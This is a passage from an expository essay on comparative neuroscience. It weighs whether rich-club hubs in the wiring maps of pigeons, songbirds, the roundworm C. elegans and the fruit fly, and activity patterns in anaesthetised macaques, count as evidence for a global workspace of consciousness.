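Only NCL and AI belong to both this club and the pigeon's group of five hubs. The songbird club includes no hippocampal region, and four of its seven regions lie outside the telencephalon. As in humans, when the analysis includes deeper structures, much of the core lies outside the part of the brain where Shanahan's hypothesis places it.

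The club also has some division of labour between receiving and sending signals. NCL and the nucleus uvaeformis are among the top 5% of nodes for in-degree but not out-degree, while the tectum and the two hypothalamic regions are in the top 5% for out-degree but not in-degree. Only AI and the hyperpallium apicale are in the top 5% for both. The club could therefore collect and broadcast signals as a group, provided its receiving members can influence its sending members.

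The songbird data have larger gaps than the pigeon data. No tracing study has focused on 41% of the nodes, and 74% of the connections rest on a single study. But the three regions that anatomists have injected most often all belong to the song system, and none of them is in the top 5% for total degree. This makes it somewhat less likely that NCL ranks high in both maps only because people have studied it often.

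### Activity in the pigeon brain

In *Mapping functional connectivity in the pigeon brain with wide-field optical imaging*, Chenard, Bice and colleagues (2026) measured which parts of the brain are active together. They shone light through the skulls of eight anaesthetised pigeons and tracked changes in blood oxygen, which follow neural activity. They compared the results with functional MRI scans of ten awake pigeons.

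The strongest correlations were between matching regions in the left and right hemispheres. Their median correlation was 0.49, compared with −0.17 for other pairs, although the method used to remove background signals can create artificial negative values. Birds lack the corpus callosum, the bundle of fibers that joins the two halves of the mammalian cortex. Their hemispheres communicate mainly through the small anterior commissure, which connects parts of the amygdala and the arcopallium. The hubs AD and AI are in the arcopallium, so they may matter for coordination between the hemispheres. The wiring map could not show this because it covered only one hemisphere.

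The imaging window covered CDL in five of the birds, but CDL did not clearly form its own cluster. In four, its activity grouped with that of the hippocampus. This fits the wiring map, where CDL has two-way connections with APH and both hippocampal nuclei. But the light reached only about half a millimetre into the brain, and Chenard and colleagues limited their MRI analysis to the top two millimetres for comparison. The three members of the rich club were out of view, so the study does not test whether they act together or broadcast anything.

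Recordings from crows provide more direct evidence about NCL. Maldarelli and Güntürkün describe two experiments in which crows reported whether they had seen a faint stimulus. In the first, the activity of NCL neurons followed the bird's report, even when the report was wrong. In the second, one group of neurons signalled that a stimulus was present and another that it was absent. This complicates a simple workspace interpretation, because the absence of a stimulus also produced a distinct response, at least in birds trained to report it. Both experiments involved recordings from NCL alone, and they note that nobody yet knows how activity in the rest of the bird's brain differs between seen and unseen stimuli.

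## The roundworm C. elegans

The roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans* has 302 neurons. In 1986, researchers published a map of the connections between them, traced in electron microscope images of thin slices. Each node in the map is a single neuron, so researchers don't have to decide where to draw boundaries between regions. They can recognise the same neurons in every worm, so each neuron has a name. For example, AVAL and AVAR are the left and right members of the pair AVA. According to *Neural Interactome*, more than 75% of the connections are the same from one worm to the next.

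The map includes chemical synapses, which carry signals in one direction, and gap junctions, which pass electrical current directly between two cells. Researchers usually treat gap junctions as two-way. Since 2023, they have also had measurements of how signals spread between neurons in the worm's head, so they can check whether the hubs in the wiring are the neurons with the widest influence.

### Eleven neurons

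In 2013, Towlson and colleagues looked for a rich club in the wiring of 279 neurons, leaving out the nearly separate network of the pharynx, the worm's feeding organ. According to *Rich-club in the brain's macrostructure*, the club has 11 members, about 4% of the neurons. Ten are command interneurons, which control crawling. The pairs AVA, AVD and AVE are for backward movement, and the pairs AVB and PVC are for forward movement. The eleventh member, DVA, senses the body's posture and helps adjust movement to it.

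These neurons take part in 52% of the connections between modules and account for 48% of the total wiring length. Taken alone, this small club has a global efficiency of 0.92, so more than four in five pairs of its members must be directly connected.

Towlson and colleagues ignored the direction of the chemical synapses, but *Hub connectivity, neuronal diversity, and gene expression in the Caenorhabditis elegans connectome* also reports a rich club in a directed version of the map. Lin and colleagues calculate that 37% of all the worm's chemical connections are matched by one in the opposite direction, five times as many as in random networks with the same degrees.

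### A minimal workspace or a motor command centre

If a rich club indicates a workspace, an animal with 302 neurons seems to have one. Supporters of the liberal reading could accept this and say the worm has a minimal workspace. *Minimal Phenomenal Consciousness in C. Elegans* uses global workspace theory, among other theories, to consider whether the worm might be conscious.

Some evidence about the worm's activity fits this view. *Synchronization properties in C. elegans* describes earlier experiments in which inhibiting several hub neurons disrupted correlations in activity across the brain, so the hubs' influence extends beyond the muscles. *Working memory by distributed neural oscillators in a simple nervous system* (2025) reports that a worm can sense an odour and delay its turn towards the source by tens of seconds. Two groups of motor command neurons maintain the memory. One group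 stops driving movement once the worm has gathered the evidence, but keeps oscillating. To count as a workspace, these neurons would also have to make the memory available to processes other than steering.

Alternatively, the club may control movement and broadcast nothing. A worm can't crawl forwards and backwards at once, so it needs a mechanism that combines input from many senses, selects one direction and drives the muscles. Such a mechanism would have many inputs and dense internal links whether or not it sent anything back to the senses. Routes from the worm's sensory neurons to its motor neurons do converge on 10 to 15 interneurons, most of them in the rich club. Towlson and colleagues argue that the value of coordinated movement justifies the resources that the club's long connections require.

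Shanahan also argued that an animal's single body forces its coalitions to compete, but such competition doesn't require broadcast. In the computer model in *A data-driven biophysical network model* (2025), over a hundred sensory neurons and interneurons send one-way input to a core of premotor neurons. With realistic input, the core switches between forward and reverse activity much as the real neurons do. In *A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics*, removing the input made the core settle into a steady state with the forward neurons more active.

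It is also unclear how much the worm depends on its hubs to combine information. Emmons (2024), in *Comprehensive analysis of the C. elegans connectome reveals novel circuits and functions*, finds that pathways from different senses converge throughout the network, and that the body-wall muscles are an important site of convergence.

The motor explanation is simpler because it accounts for which neurons belong to the club. Zacks and Jablonka's standard requires links with perception, memory and value as well as motor control. The 52% figure ignores direction, so it can't show how many connections carry signals back to those systems.

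If this explanation is right, a nervous system can have a rich club without a workspace, so the rich clubs of mammals and birds are weaker evidence of a workspace than they seem. If the worm does have a minimal workspace, those rich clubs keep their value as evidence, but the theory's proponents then have to explain how much a workspace with so few specialists has in common with ours.

### Stimulating one neuron at a time

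Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, measured how strongly neurons in the worm's head affect each other, and whether they excite or inhibit their targets. They bred worms whose neurons contain a light-sensitive protein, so a laser can activate them, and a fluorescent indicator of calcium, which rises when a neuron is active. They held each worm still and, every 30 seconds, stimulated a different neuron for 0.3 or 0.5 seconds while recording the responses of the others in the head. Coloured markers helped them identify each cell.

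The combined results from 113 worms cover 23,433 pairs of neurons, about two-thirds of all possible pairs in the head. In 1,310 pairs, or 6%, the second neuron responded reliably enough to pass a strict statistical test. Many other pairs responded too variably, or had too few trials, to classify either way.

The wiring only loosely predicted these responses. Directly connected neurons were the most likely to affect each other, and the likelihood fell as the number of steps between neurons grew. But a large fraction of directly connected pairs showed no effect.

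Because a signal can also take indirect routes, Randi and colleagues simulated the whole network, using synapse counts to set the strength of connections and gene activity to set their sign. The simulation's predictions of response size had a negative *R*², meaning they were less accurate than guessing the average response for every pair. Agreement remained poor even when they fitted the strengths and signs to the measurements, if the model included only the connections in the map.

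Signals outside synapses explain part of the mismatch. Neurons can release some molecules into the surrounding fluid from small packets called dense-core vesicles. Randi and colleagues repeated the experiment in 18 mutant worms that lacked a protein needed for this release. A smaller proportion of pairs responded in the mutants, and the wiring predicted their responses better, though still poorly.

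The neuron RID, for example, has only a few weak outgoing synapses, but stimulating it strongly activated the sensory neuron types URX, ADL and AWB. The shortest wired routes to them take two or three steps and depend on single synapses found in only one of the four worms mapped. In the mutants, the responses were weak or absent.

Randi and colleagues found 53 pairs that responded in normal worms but reliably failed to respond in the mutants. These make up 4% of the 1,310 responding pairs, but that is a minimum, because the test misses pairs that also have a working synaptic route.

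A later model from the same laboratory supports a larger role for the wiring. For *Bridging the gap between the connectome and whole-brain activity in C. elegans*, Matthew Creamer, Andrew Leifer and colleagues trained a model on part of the stimulation data and used it to predict the rest. The model could learn the strength of each connection in the map but could not add new ones. According to The Transmitter's *Worms help untangle brain structure/function mystery*, it captured responses even between neurons with no direct synapse, by using indirect routes. It did poorly when the researchers scrambled the map or did not require the model to follow it. Leifer concludes that "most signaling is happening along the wires".

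Comparisons with scrambled wiring need care, because *When Does the Real Wiring Win?* (2026) finds that in models of the fruit fly the result can depend on the choice of null model and on whether each version of the model is tuned separately. Still, the worm results partly support Shanahan's premise that physical connections are good evidence of how influence flows. The wiring limits the routes that most signals can take, but the modellers needed recordings of activity to learn how strong the signalling is along each route.

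### Hubs of wiring and hubs of signalling

The worm's wiring and signaling networks might share a broad organisation even if the wiring does not predict the signals between individual pairs of neurons. Dvali, Seguin and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging network architecture of the C. elegans connectome and signaling network*, tested this by looking for a rich club in the wiring of the worm's 188 head neurons and another in the measured signals between them. Their analysis therefore leaves out PVC and DVA, whose cell bodies are in the tail.

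The wiring club has 15 members and the signalling club has 16, but they share only the AVE pair. A neuron's number of wired connections correlated only weakly with its number of signalling connections (*r* = 0.22). The wiring club consists mostly of interneurons, whereas the signalling club is split fairly evenly among sensory neurons, interneurons and motor neurons. Two members of the signalling club belong to the pharynx, which has only two synaptic connections with the rest of the nervous system. In the signalling network, pharyngeal neurons tend to have more outgoing connections than incoming ones, which Dvali and colleagues suggest may spread information about feeding.

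This is direct evidence that a rich club in a wiring map need not contain the most influential neurons. A neuron with many outputs may affect each target only weakly. But the two networks also define edges differently, as direct contacts in the wiring map and as effects by any route in the signalling network. A sensory neuron that excited AVA could therefore count as a signalling hub because AVA passed the signal on to twenty others.

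The measurements also have limits. Neurons that the researchers had recorded more often tended to have more signalling connections (*r* = 0.71), although the club's members had more than recording frequency alone would predict. The genetic changes also slowed the worms, which crawled at about 0.02 millimetres per second when free to move, compared with 0.15 for normal worms. A brief, modest stimulus to one neuron may be too weak to cause ignition, so the absence of a widespread response would not rule out a workspace. Randi and colleagues say that testing for such nonlinear effects will require stimulating several neurons at once.

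### Broadcast without synapses

Many of the molecules that neurons release from dense-core vesicles are neuropeptides, short chains of amino acids. They diffuse through the surrounding fluid and can act on any neuron within range that has a matching receptor. Electron microscope images show where neurons form synapses, but not which peptides a neuron makes or which distant cells have the receptors. Both depend on which genes are active in each cell. Even a complete map of synapses therefore leaves out this kind of broadcast.

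Ripoll-Sánchez, Watteyne and colleagues (2023), in *The neuropeptidergic connectome of C. elegans*, inferred the missing edges from three kinds of data. Laboratory tests identified 92 pairings in which a peptide activates a receptor. Gene activity showed which neurons make each peptide or receptor, and anatomical maps showed which neurons are close enough to communicate. In the more cautious version of their network, one neuron connects to another if it makes a peptide that the other can detect and their fibres run in the same bundle.

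In this network, 95% of connections join neurons with no chemical synapse between them. The network also connects parts of the nervous system that are isolated in the synaptic map. The CAN neurons, which the worm needs to survive, have no chemical synapses but exchange many peptide signals with other neurons. When Ripoll-Sánchez and colleagues allowed peptides to travel between bundles in the same part of the body, every type of pharyngeal neuron received at least 90% of its peptide connections from outside the pharynx.

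Monoamines, such as dopamine and serotonin, form another chemical network. *The Multilayer Connectome of Caenorhabditis elegans* describes this network's rich club, which contains no interneurons. The worm therefore has at least four networks with a rich club, and the clubs have different members.

| Network | Possible connections present | Size of rich club | Members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synapses | 2.5% | 11 neurons | Ten command interneurons and DVA |
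| Measured signals, head only | 3.3% | 16 neurons | Sensory neurons, interneurons and motor neurons |
| Monoamines | 2.4% | Fewer than 20 neurons | Sensory and motor neurons |
| Neuropeptides, cautious version | 34% | 156 neurons | More than half the nervous system |

All 11 members of the synaptic club are among the 25 best-connected neurons in the peptide network. But six neurons rank above them: the pairs AVK and PVQ, and the single neurons PVT and PVR. None of the six is exceptional in the synaptic map. AVK and PVT release no classical neurotransmitter or monoamine, and researchers have linked both to sleep and arousal.

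The peptide network has some of the features of a workspace. Its best-connected neurons have many inputs as well as many outputs, and connections often run in both directions. Ripoll-Sánchez and colleagues also found a group of hubs that links two groups with few direct connections to each other, one mainly motor and the other containing many sensory neurons. In 23 of the 92 peptide-receptor networks, a few neurons broadcast to many.

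But a rich club with 156 members is too large to meet the condition of small size, and the network seems poorly suited to selecting one content at a time. Different peptides can act in parallel on different receptors, so one signal need not exclude another. AVK and PVT are also linked to sleep and arousal, which suggests that some of this broadcasting sets the animal's general state. Broadcasting of that kind is closer to the diffuse system in which Baars first placed the workspace, and Mashour and colleagues' objection applies here too, because a level of wakefulness is not a content.

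The peptide network also shows only possible signals, because finding a peptide in one neuron and a matching receptor in another doesn't show that a signal passes between them. The stimulation experiments confirm that some of these signals exist and can act within a second. Peptide signals may matter less for rapid communication in larger animals. Mammals have neuropeptides too, but Randi and colleagues point out that diffusion suits a body as small as the worm's, and that distance may limit the speed, strength and reach of these signals in a larger brain.

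## The fruit fly

The fruit fly, *Drosophila melanogaster*, is the most complex animal whose brain researchers have mapped completely at the level of single neurons. Its brain has more than 400 times as many neurons as the roundworm's whole nervous system. It also has separate regions for vision, smell, navigation and learning, so a workspace would have to connect many more kinds of specialized system than in the worm.

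The map that Lin and colleagues analysed comes from electron microscope images of one seven-day-old female and contains 127,978 neurons. A computer program located the synapses, and nobody could check them all by hand, so Lin and colleagues counted a connection only where one neuron has at least five synapses onto another. This cut the number of connections from 14.7 million to 2,613,129. According to *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain*, the map also covers many of the fibres that run down to the nerve cord, the fly's counterpart of the spinal cord. The map lacks gap junctions and neuropeptides, so it misses the kind of signalling outside synapses that matters in the worm.

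On average, each neuron sends signals to about 20 others and receives signals from about 20, so only 0.016% of the possible connections exist. Yet 93.3% of the neurons belong to a single component in which every neuron can reach every other along directed connections. The mean directed path in this component is 4.42 steps, and the longest is 13. Signals from almost any neuron could therefore reach almost any other, but this doesn't require a core. If we ignore direction, the fly's mean path is 3.91 steps, and Lin and colleagues estimate that a purely random network with as many connections would have a shorter one, 3.57 steps.

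### A rich club of 40,000 neurons

Lin and colleagues found a rich club among neurons with a total degree (inputs plus outputs) above 37. It has 40,218 members, just over 30% of the brain's neurons. The connection density among them is 0.087%, 5.4 times that of the whole brain. About 1.4 million connections run between them, more than half the brain's total.

Almost all of this density follows from how many connections the members have. In random networks that keep every neuron's in-degree and out-degree, the same neurons are more than five times as densely linked as average. At the cut-off, the real club is only 1% denser than its random counterparts, or roughly 14,000 extra connections. The excess peaks at 2.76% among neurons with a degree of at least 75 and disappears by a degree of 93.

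The 1% figure is Lin and colleagues' own criterion. They didn't use the usual cut-off based on standard deviations, because in a network this large even a tiny excess would pass it. In their preprint, they acknowledge that the exact cut-off is arbitrary. If they had required 3%, they would have found no rich club.

The excess also disappears under a stricter null model. Lin and colleagues assigned each neuron to one of 78 brain regions, based on where most of its output synapses are. They then generated random networks that preserved each neuron's degrees and the number of connections within and between regions. The real club is no denser than the clubs in these networks. This agrees with Rubinov's result for coarser maps of the fly brain.

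Whether a rich club appears also depends on the direction of the connections. Lin and colleagues found one between in-degrees of 10 and 54 when they ranked neurons by in-degree alone, but none at any threshold when they ranked them by out-degree alone. The neurons with the most outputs always had fewer connections with each other than in the random networks. In the twelve-node example, the same contrast appeared when the core could collect signals but not send them back.

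The fly's case is less extreme, since neurons with many inputs also tend to have many outputs (*r* = 0.76). The optic lobes may also distort the ranking, because they contain more than half of the brain's neurons, including many with far more outputs than inputs. Analyzing the central brain, the part between the optic lobes, separately might give a different result.

### Looking for a smaller core

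A club of 40,000 neurons could still contain a small core. To see whether a few neurons hold the brain together, Lin and colleagues removed neurons in order of total degree, starting with the highest. The giant component stayed whole until they reached neurons with a degree of about 50, then split into the left and right hemispheres. They also write that the split came after they had removed about 60% of the neurons, but fewer than a third have a degree above 37, so the two figures conflict. Either way, the brain stayed connected after they had removed all its best-connected neurons.

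This is weaker evidence against a core than it seems. The human network that Alstott and colleagues tested also survived most deletions by degree, but broke apart much sooner when they deleted parcels by betweenness. Lin and colleagues removed neurons only by degree or at random, so they could have missed a small core of neurons that are central without having many connections. The test also doesn't measure how much longer the remaining paths became.

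The neurons with the highest degrees are unlikely to belong to a core. Above a degree of about 92, neurons are no longer preferentially linked to each other, and those with the most connections have fewer links with each other than expected by chance. Most of them release GABA, an inhibitory transmitter.

Some highly branched inhibitory neurons, such as the APL neurons in the mushroom body (the fly's main centre for learning), provide feedback inhibition throughout a single region. In some of these neurons, activity can stay within one branch, so a neuron with thousands of connections may perform many local computations instead of spreading one signal widely. Moreover, in Dehaene and Changeux's theory, excitatory neurons carry the broadcast, and inhibition only suppresses competing signals.

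Ignition would also need loops in which neurons excite each other. In the fly, 13.8% of connections are matched by one running the other way, about 44 times the share in random networks with the same degrees. But these two-way connections most often join an excitatory neuron to an inhibitory one, and they join two excitatory neurons less often than expected from the mix of transmitters. The three most common kinds of three-neuron cycle also contain at least one inhibitory neuron. This wiring seems better suited to restraining activity than to sustaining it, although some excitatory loops exist.

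The rich club also lies slightly closer to the senses than the average neuron. Lin and colleagues measured this distance by simulating a signal that spreads from the sensory neurons. At each step, the signal's chance of reaching a neuron rises with the share of that neuron's input synapses that come from neurons already reached, and it is certain to reach the neuron once that share is 30%. They ran the simulation 10,000 times and ranked all neurons by the average step at which the signal reached them.

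Rich-club neurons have a mean rank at the 44th percentile, where 50 is average. Dehaene and Changeux place the sensory areas at the periphery, so this counts slightly against the workspace interpretation. However, the rich club is closer than average to each of the senses tested, as we would expect of a core with wide input.

Lin and colleagues also simulated a random walk, which moves from neuron to neuron by following arcs at random. It spends 61.2% of its time on 3% of the neurons. Many of these have connections in the gnathal ganglia, a region that exchanges signals with the body and has many links to the nerve cord. When the walk follows the arcs backwards, towards the sources of signals, it spends 42.4% of its time on 3% of the neurons, many of them with synapses in early visual and olfactory regions. Paths therefore tend to fan out near the senses and converge near the outputs. In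 a workspace core, paths would have to converge on and fan out from the same group of neurons. The walk is only a rough guide, since a real neuron signals to all its targets at once.

### Broadcasters, integrators and balanced neurons

Lin and colleagues call some members of the rich club "broadcasters", but they use the word differently from workspace theorists. They define broadcasters as neurons with at least five times as many outputs as inputs, integrators as neurons with at least five times as many inputs as outputs, and the rest as balanced. They label only neurons that lie wholly within the brain, which leaves out about 1,800 members of the rich club.

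| Group | Neurons | Share of the brain | Many inputs | Many outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcasters | 676 | 0.5% | no | yes |
| Integrators | 638 | 0.5% | yes | no |
| Balanced neurons | 37,093 | 29% | mostly | mostly |

A neuron with six inputs and 32 outputs counts as a broadcaster, although it can receive signals from only a few specialists. About 63% of broadcasters lie wholly within the optic lobes and only 19% within the central brain. Many belong to two cell types, Mi1 and Tm3, that help the fly detect motion. They pass visual signals to many other neurons, but as a step in visual processing rather than a broadcast to specialists of every kind.

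Integrators are more common in the central brain, which contains 45% of them, and another 33% carry signals there from the optic lobes. A large fraction release dopamine and may take part in learning. Integrators and broadcasters could in principle form a workspace together, with integrators collecting signals and passing them to broadcasters. Lin and colleagues do not report how strongly the two groups are connected, and the groups' different locations make this less likely.

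A workspace core needs both wide input and wide output, so the balanced neurons are better candidates. But "balanced" also includes neurons with 30 inputs and eight outputs, and neurons whose partners all belong to the same small circuit. Balanced neurons also make up more than a quarter of the brain, which is far too many for a small core. Even in the central brain, well over half of the neurons belong to the rich club. The groups that are small enough for a core lack either inputs or outputs.

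We can't compare these percentages directly with those for mammals and birds, because each node in those maps is a whole region. The pigeon's five hubs are 10% of its regions, but only some of the neurons in them may have wide connections. *Toward the Drosophila connectome* (Shih, Sporns and Chiang, 2013) combined images of more than 20,000 single neurons into a region-level map of the fly. The network is hierarchical and strongly small-world, and other maps at this scale have rich clubs. The fly could therefore have a core of regions without a core of neurons, and a neuron-level map of a mammal might show the same.

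### Brain and nerve cord together

The brain map cuts off the neurons that connect the brain with the rest of the body. *Distributed control circuits across a brain-and-cord connectome* (2026) describes a map of about 160,000 neurons in the brain and nerve cord of another adult female. The researchers identified many of the sense organs, muscles and glands that these neurons serve, so they could study how signals travel from the senses to the neurons that control muscles, hormones and internal organs.

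They estimated these effects with a measure called influence, which assumes that a neuron's activity is a weighted sum of its inputs' activity. Each input's weight is its share of the neuron's incoming synapses. If neuron A supplies 20 of neuron B's 200 incoming synapses, holding A's activity at 1 raises B's by 0.1. If B supplies a tenth of neuron C's incoming synapses, C's activity rises by 0.01. The calculation combines the effects of all routes once the network has settled. The researchers then took the logarithm, so the score falls roughly in proportion to the number of steps between neurons.

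By this measure, most groups of effectors receive their strongest influence from sensors in the same part of the body. The neurons that move the pharynx, for example, respond most to sensors in the pharynx. Movement changes what the sensors detect, which completes a local feedback loop. Weaker long-range connections link these loops. Sensors in the crop, where the fly stores food, also influence the pharynx and could stop the fly from feeding when the crop is filling too fast.

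About 1,300 descending neurons and 1,850 ascending neurons link the brain and the cord. The researchers sorted them into clusters with similar connections and matched most of the clusters to a behaviour, such as walking, feeding or escape. The matches are tentative, because earlier work had established a function for only 9.3% of these neurons. Some clusters could recruit or suppress others. One circuit that responds to touch and vibration can stiffen the legs while inhibiting a neuron that starts walking, so a threatened fly would brace and stay still.

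Finally, the researchers divided most of the central brain and cord into 13 networks. Ten strongly influence at least one group of effectors. The exceptions are the network around the central complex (the fly's navigation centre) and the left and right olfactory networks, which contain most of the mushroom body. The central complex and the mushroom body strongly influence only a few ascending and descending neurons, mainly ones involved in walking and steering. The researchers conclude that the two regions supervise some actions but are not essential for action in general, citing earlier experiments in which disrupting these regions had only limited and specific effects on behaviour.

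### Supervision and broadcast

This conclusion is weaker evidence against a global workspace than it first appears. According to global workspace theory, specialist processes handle most behaviour unconsciously, and local feedback loops are a good example of these. A region's influence on muscles is also the wrong measure of broadcast, because broadcast has to reach other specialist processes.

A more serious problem is that the networks of the central complex and the mushroom body receive few connections from the other networks. These two regions are natural places to look for an insect workspace, and some researchers have credited them with attention and selecting actions. Lin and colleagues also found that two parts of the central complex have a larger share of internal connections than any other region of the brain. The central complex therefore fits poorly with the conditions of wide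 input and wide output.

Another difficulty is that Shanahan supposed competition takes place in the connective core, whereas behaviours in the fly seem able to suppress each other through direct inhibitory connections, as in the circuit that stops walking. If these circuits work as their wiring suggests, an animal can settle on one action without a shared site for competition.

The ascending and descending neurons come closest to a small connective group. They make up about 2% of the neurons in the brain and nerve cord, have outputs in both, and connect with other networks more than the average neuron does. They also lie on many of the shortest paths from sensors to effectors, partly because any signal between the brain and the cord must pass through them.

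But like the worm's command interneurons, they mainly coordinate movement and the state of the body. They outnumber effector neurons by about three to one, and many form parallel pathways with slightly different inputs and outputs. This suggests many specialised channels rather than a single shared one.

The influence scores cannot rule out a workspace. They don't distinguish excitatory from inhibitory connections, so two routes that would cancel each other count as a strong influence. The underlying model is also linear, so doubling the input always doubles the response, and the model cannot produce the sudden jump of ignition. The researchers state that the scores don't demonstrate functional connections and cannot replace experiments. The map also has gaps, with neurons identified on both sides of only 18% of its synapses.

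The learning centre, or mushroom body, looks different in the young fly. *The connectome of an insect brain* (2023) maps the complete brain of a fly larva, with 3,016 neurons and 548,000 synapses. Signals from different senses meet throughout this brain, and its most recurrent circuits consist of the input and output neurons of the learning centre. These circuits have the kind of loops a core would need, and they combine sensation, memory and value. But a region can have many loops without broadcasting to the rest of the brain, and in the adult the mushroom body directly influences only a few kinds of action. The widespread mixing of the senses in the larva also suggests that its brain doesn't need a single place to combine them.

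### The case for insect experience

The best-known argument that insects have experiences, made by Klein and Barron (2016) in *Insects have the capacity for subjective experience*, relies on Bjorn Merker's theory of the midbrain, not on a workspace. In Merker's theory, the capacity for experience in vertebrates depends on the midbrain and nearby structures rather than the cortex. These structures combine information from the senses with information about the body's needs into a single model of the animal moving through its surroundings. The model helps the animal tell movement in the world from the effects of its own movement, and choose between competing actions. Klein and Barron support the theory by arguing that damage to the cortex changes what people are aware of, while the capacity to be aware at all is more sensitive to damage in the midbrain.

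They then look for the same functions in insects. The central complex tracks the moving animal's position, as the superior colliculus does in the mammalian midbrain. The mushroom bodies add memory, and small clusters of neurons signal states such as hunger. The protocerebrum, a large region where these pathways meet, helps select an action. Birch describes this as an argument from analogy backed by a specific theory of consciousness.

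Klein and Barron exclude the roundworm, even though it can learn and has a centralised nervous system, because it has no spatial senses. A hungry worm searches at random, whereas a hungry ant or bee returns to places where it has found food before.

Many critics reject the claim about the midbrain. *Neural Design Principles for Subjective Experience* argues that human experience requires the cortex. Allen-Hermanson (2016), in *Is cortex unnecessary?*, argues that Klein and Barron overestimate the strength of their evidence, and notes that a study they cite on recovery from anaesthesia also found activity in the cortex. Paul and Mendl (2016) cite blindsight, in which people with damaged vision report seeing nothing in part of their visual field but can still avoid obstacles there and adjust their grip to an object's size. The processing that guides action may therefore occur without experience.

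Klein and Barron (2016) reply in *Insect consciousness* by distinguishing the capacity for experience from its contents. They accept that damage to the visual cortex can remove visual experience, but argue that a person with blindsight still has other experiences. They add that the anaesthesia study found very little cortical activity when consciousness returned. The blindsight argument defends their claim about capacity, but it doesn't show that the midbrain could support experience by itself.

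The brain-and-cord map bears on a different part of the argument, which is whether the insect brain controls behaviour centrally. Merker himself had excluded insects because he thought their nervous systems were decentralised and selected actions locally. He drew on a design for walking robots in which simple control modules override one another. Klein and Barron call his view outdated, because small lesions near the central complex can abolish an insect's voluntary behaviour. *Distributed control circuits across a brain-and-cord connectome* compares the fly's wiring to the same robotic design. If the comparison holds, the insect brain has less central control than the analogy with the midbrain assumes. Klein and Barron could still reply that experience depends on an integrated model of the world, whether or not that model controls every action.

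Shanahan (2016), in *Consciousness as integrated perception, motivation, cognition, and action*, tries to reconcile Klein and Barron's case with workspace theory. Habitual human behaviour makes this difficult. When people brush their teeth, their brains have to locate the toothbrush, select it and guide the hand to it, which seems to meet Klein and Barron's criteria. Yet people may be unable to report any of this afterwards, so it counts as unconscious under workspace theory.

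Shanahan rejects the idea that they are conscious of the toothbrush but not aware of being conscious of it, because from their own point of view its position made no difference to the experience. He proposes that the same behaviour can indicate consciousness in one species and not in another. On his account, an animal is conscious when its brain integrates whatever resources it has. In humans these include language, working memory and planning, and brushing one's teeth does not draw on them all. An insect has much less to integrate, so simpler behaviour might draw on all its resources. In their reply, Klein and Barron say they had assumed that workspace theory would demand unreasonably sophisticated abilities, and they welcome "interesting points of convergence".

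Shanahan's proposal removes the bias towards the human cortex, but it makes the theory harder to test with a wiring map. He still attributes the integrated state in large brains to a connective core, and researchers have not found a small core in the fly's wiring. A supporter could argue that a small brain can integrate its resources without a core, so the fly's short paths and giant component are enough, but then so are those of many networks that nobody considers conscious. The proposal also gives no clear reason to exclude the roundworm, which might integrate the few resources it has. Klein and Barron can exclude it only because they also require a model of the animal in space.

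Much of the current evidence about insect experience comes from behaviour. *The exploration of consciousness in insects* (Chittka, Skeels and colleagues, 2025) reviews research on emotion, attention, prediction, sleep and the distinction between self and other, and concludes that there is still no formal certainty that insects are conscious. *Phenomenal interface theory* argues that even if behaviour convinces us that they are, we would still need a theory to explain how and why. Workspace theory could supply one, but its supporters would have to identify the fly's workspace by its activity, because no small group of neurons stands out in the wiring.

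## The same wiring awake, unconscious and in simulation

An anaesthetic can end consciousness within minutes and usually wears off within hours. The brain's long axons don't disappear and grow back in that time, so an animal has practically the same connectome awake and under anaesthesia. If a global workspace makes contents conscious, it must be working when the animal is awake and not when it is unconscious. Long-range wiring therefore cannot be enough for a working workspace.

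Even a perfect map of every axon would be the same whether the animal was awake or unconscious, so a better map would not weaken this argument. Propofol and ketamine change how strongly neurons affect each other without removing any connections. Propofol strengthens the inhibitory effect of GABA, while ketamine blocks the NMDA receptor, through which many excitatory signals act.

The usual reply is that wiring shows a capacity. A brain may keep the wiring for a workspace while the workspace is idle, just as a radio keeps its circuits when it is switched off. This is reasonable, but to establish a capacity to broadcast, researchers still have to show that the core broadcasts in some state of the brain. They can look for that in awake monkeys and people. For the pigeon and the fly, almost all the evidence still comes from the wiring map.

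### Macaques under anaesthesia

In *Signature of consciousness in the dynamics of resting-state brain activity* (2015), Barttfeld, Uhrig and colleagues scanned macaques with functional MRI during wakefulness and under moderate and deep propofol sedation. They divided the cortex into 82 regions and measured how closely the activity of each pair rose and fell together in overlapping 84-second windows. They used a clustering program to sort the windows into seven recurring patterns, then ranked the patterns by their similarity to the anatomical connections reported in tracer studies, with pattern 7 the most similar.

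In awake monkeys, a pattern's similarity to the wiring was unrelated to how often it occurred (*R*² = 0.001). Under sedation, the patterns most like the wiring became the most common (*R*² = 0.93 for moderate sedation and 0.87 for deep). Pattern 7 occurred 16% of the time in wakefulness, 41% under moderate sedation and 48% under deep sedation, while patterns 1 and 2 never occurred under sedation. Pattern 1 had strong positive or negative correlations even between distant regions, whereas the strong correlations in pattern 7 were mostly between nearby regions.

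Uhrig and colleagues (2018) repeated the test with ketamine and the inhaled anaesthetic sevoflurane to see whether the effect was specific to propofol. They analysed 157 scans of five macaques, three in each condition, and clustered all the data into a new set of seven patterns.

| Condition | Average rank of the patterns | Time in pattern 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Awake | 3.6 | 32% |
| Ketamine | 6.1 | 61% |
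| Moderate propofol | 6.2 | 67% |
| Deep propofol | 6.2 | 58% |
| Moderate sevoflurane | 5.1 | 31% |
| Deep sevoflurane | 5.8 | 53% |

Drugs with different molecular targets all made activity follow the wiring more closely. The propofol scans came from the earlier experiment, so only the ketamine and sevoflurane results are new evidence. Pattern 7 alone does not indicate unconsciousness, because awake monkeys spent about a third of their time in it, as much as monkeys under moderate sevoflurane did. Pattern 1 distinguishes the states more clearly because it occurred only in wakefulness.

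Uhrig and colleagues also looked at the regions they regard as the macaque's workspace. Under every drug, the posterior cingulate and parietal cortex became much less correlated with the rest of these regions, while correlations within the frontal cortex persisted and sometimes grew. So a core can keep all its wiring while its frontal and parietal parts stop acting together. Correlation has no direction, so these results can't show whether the core had stopped receiving signals, sending them, or both.

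The method is also far too slow to observe a broadcast. Baars and colleagues estimate that a broadcast lasts 100 to 200 milliseconds, so an 84-second window could contain several hundred. The seven patterns are general modes of activity rather than specific contents.

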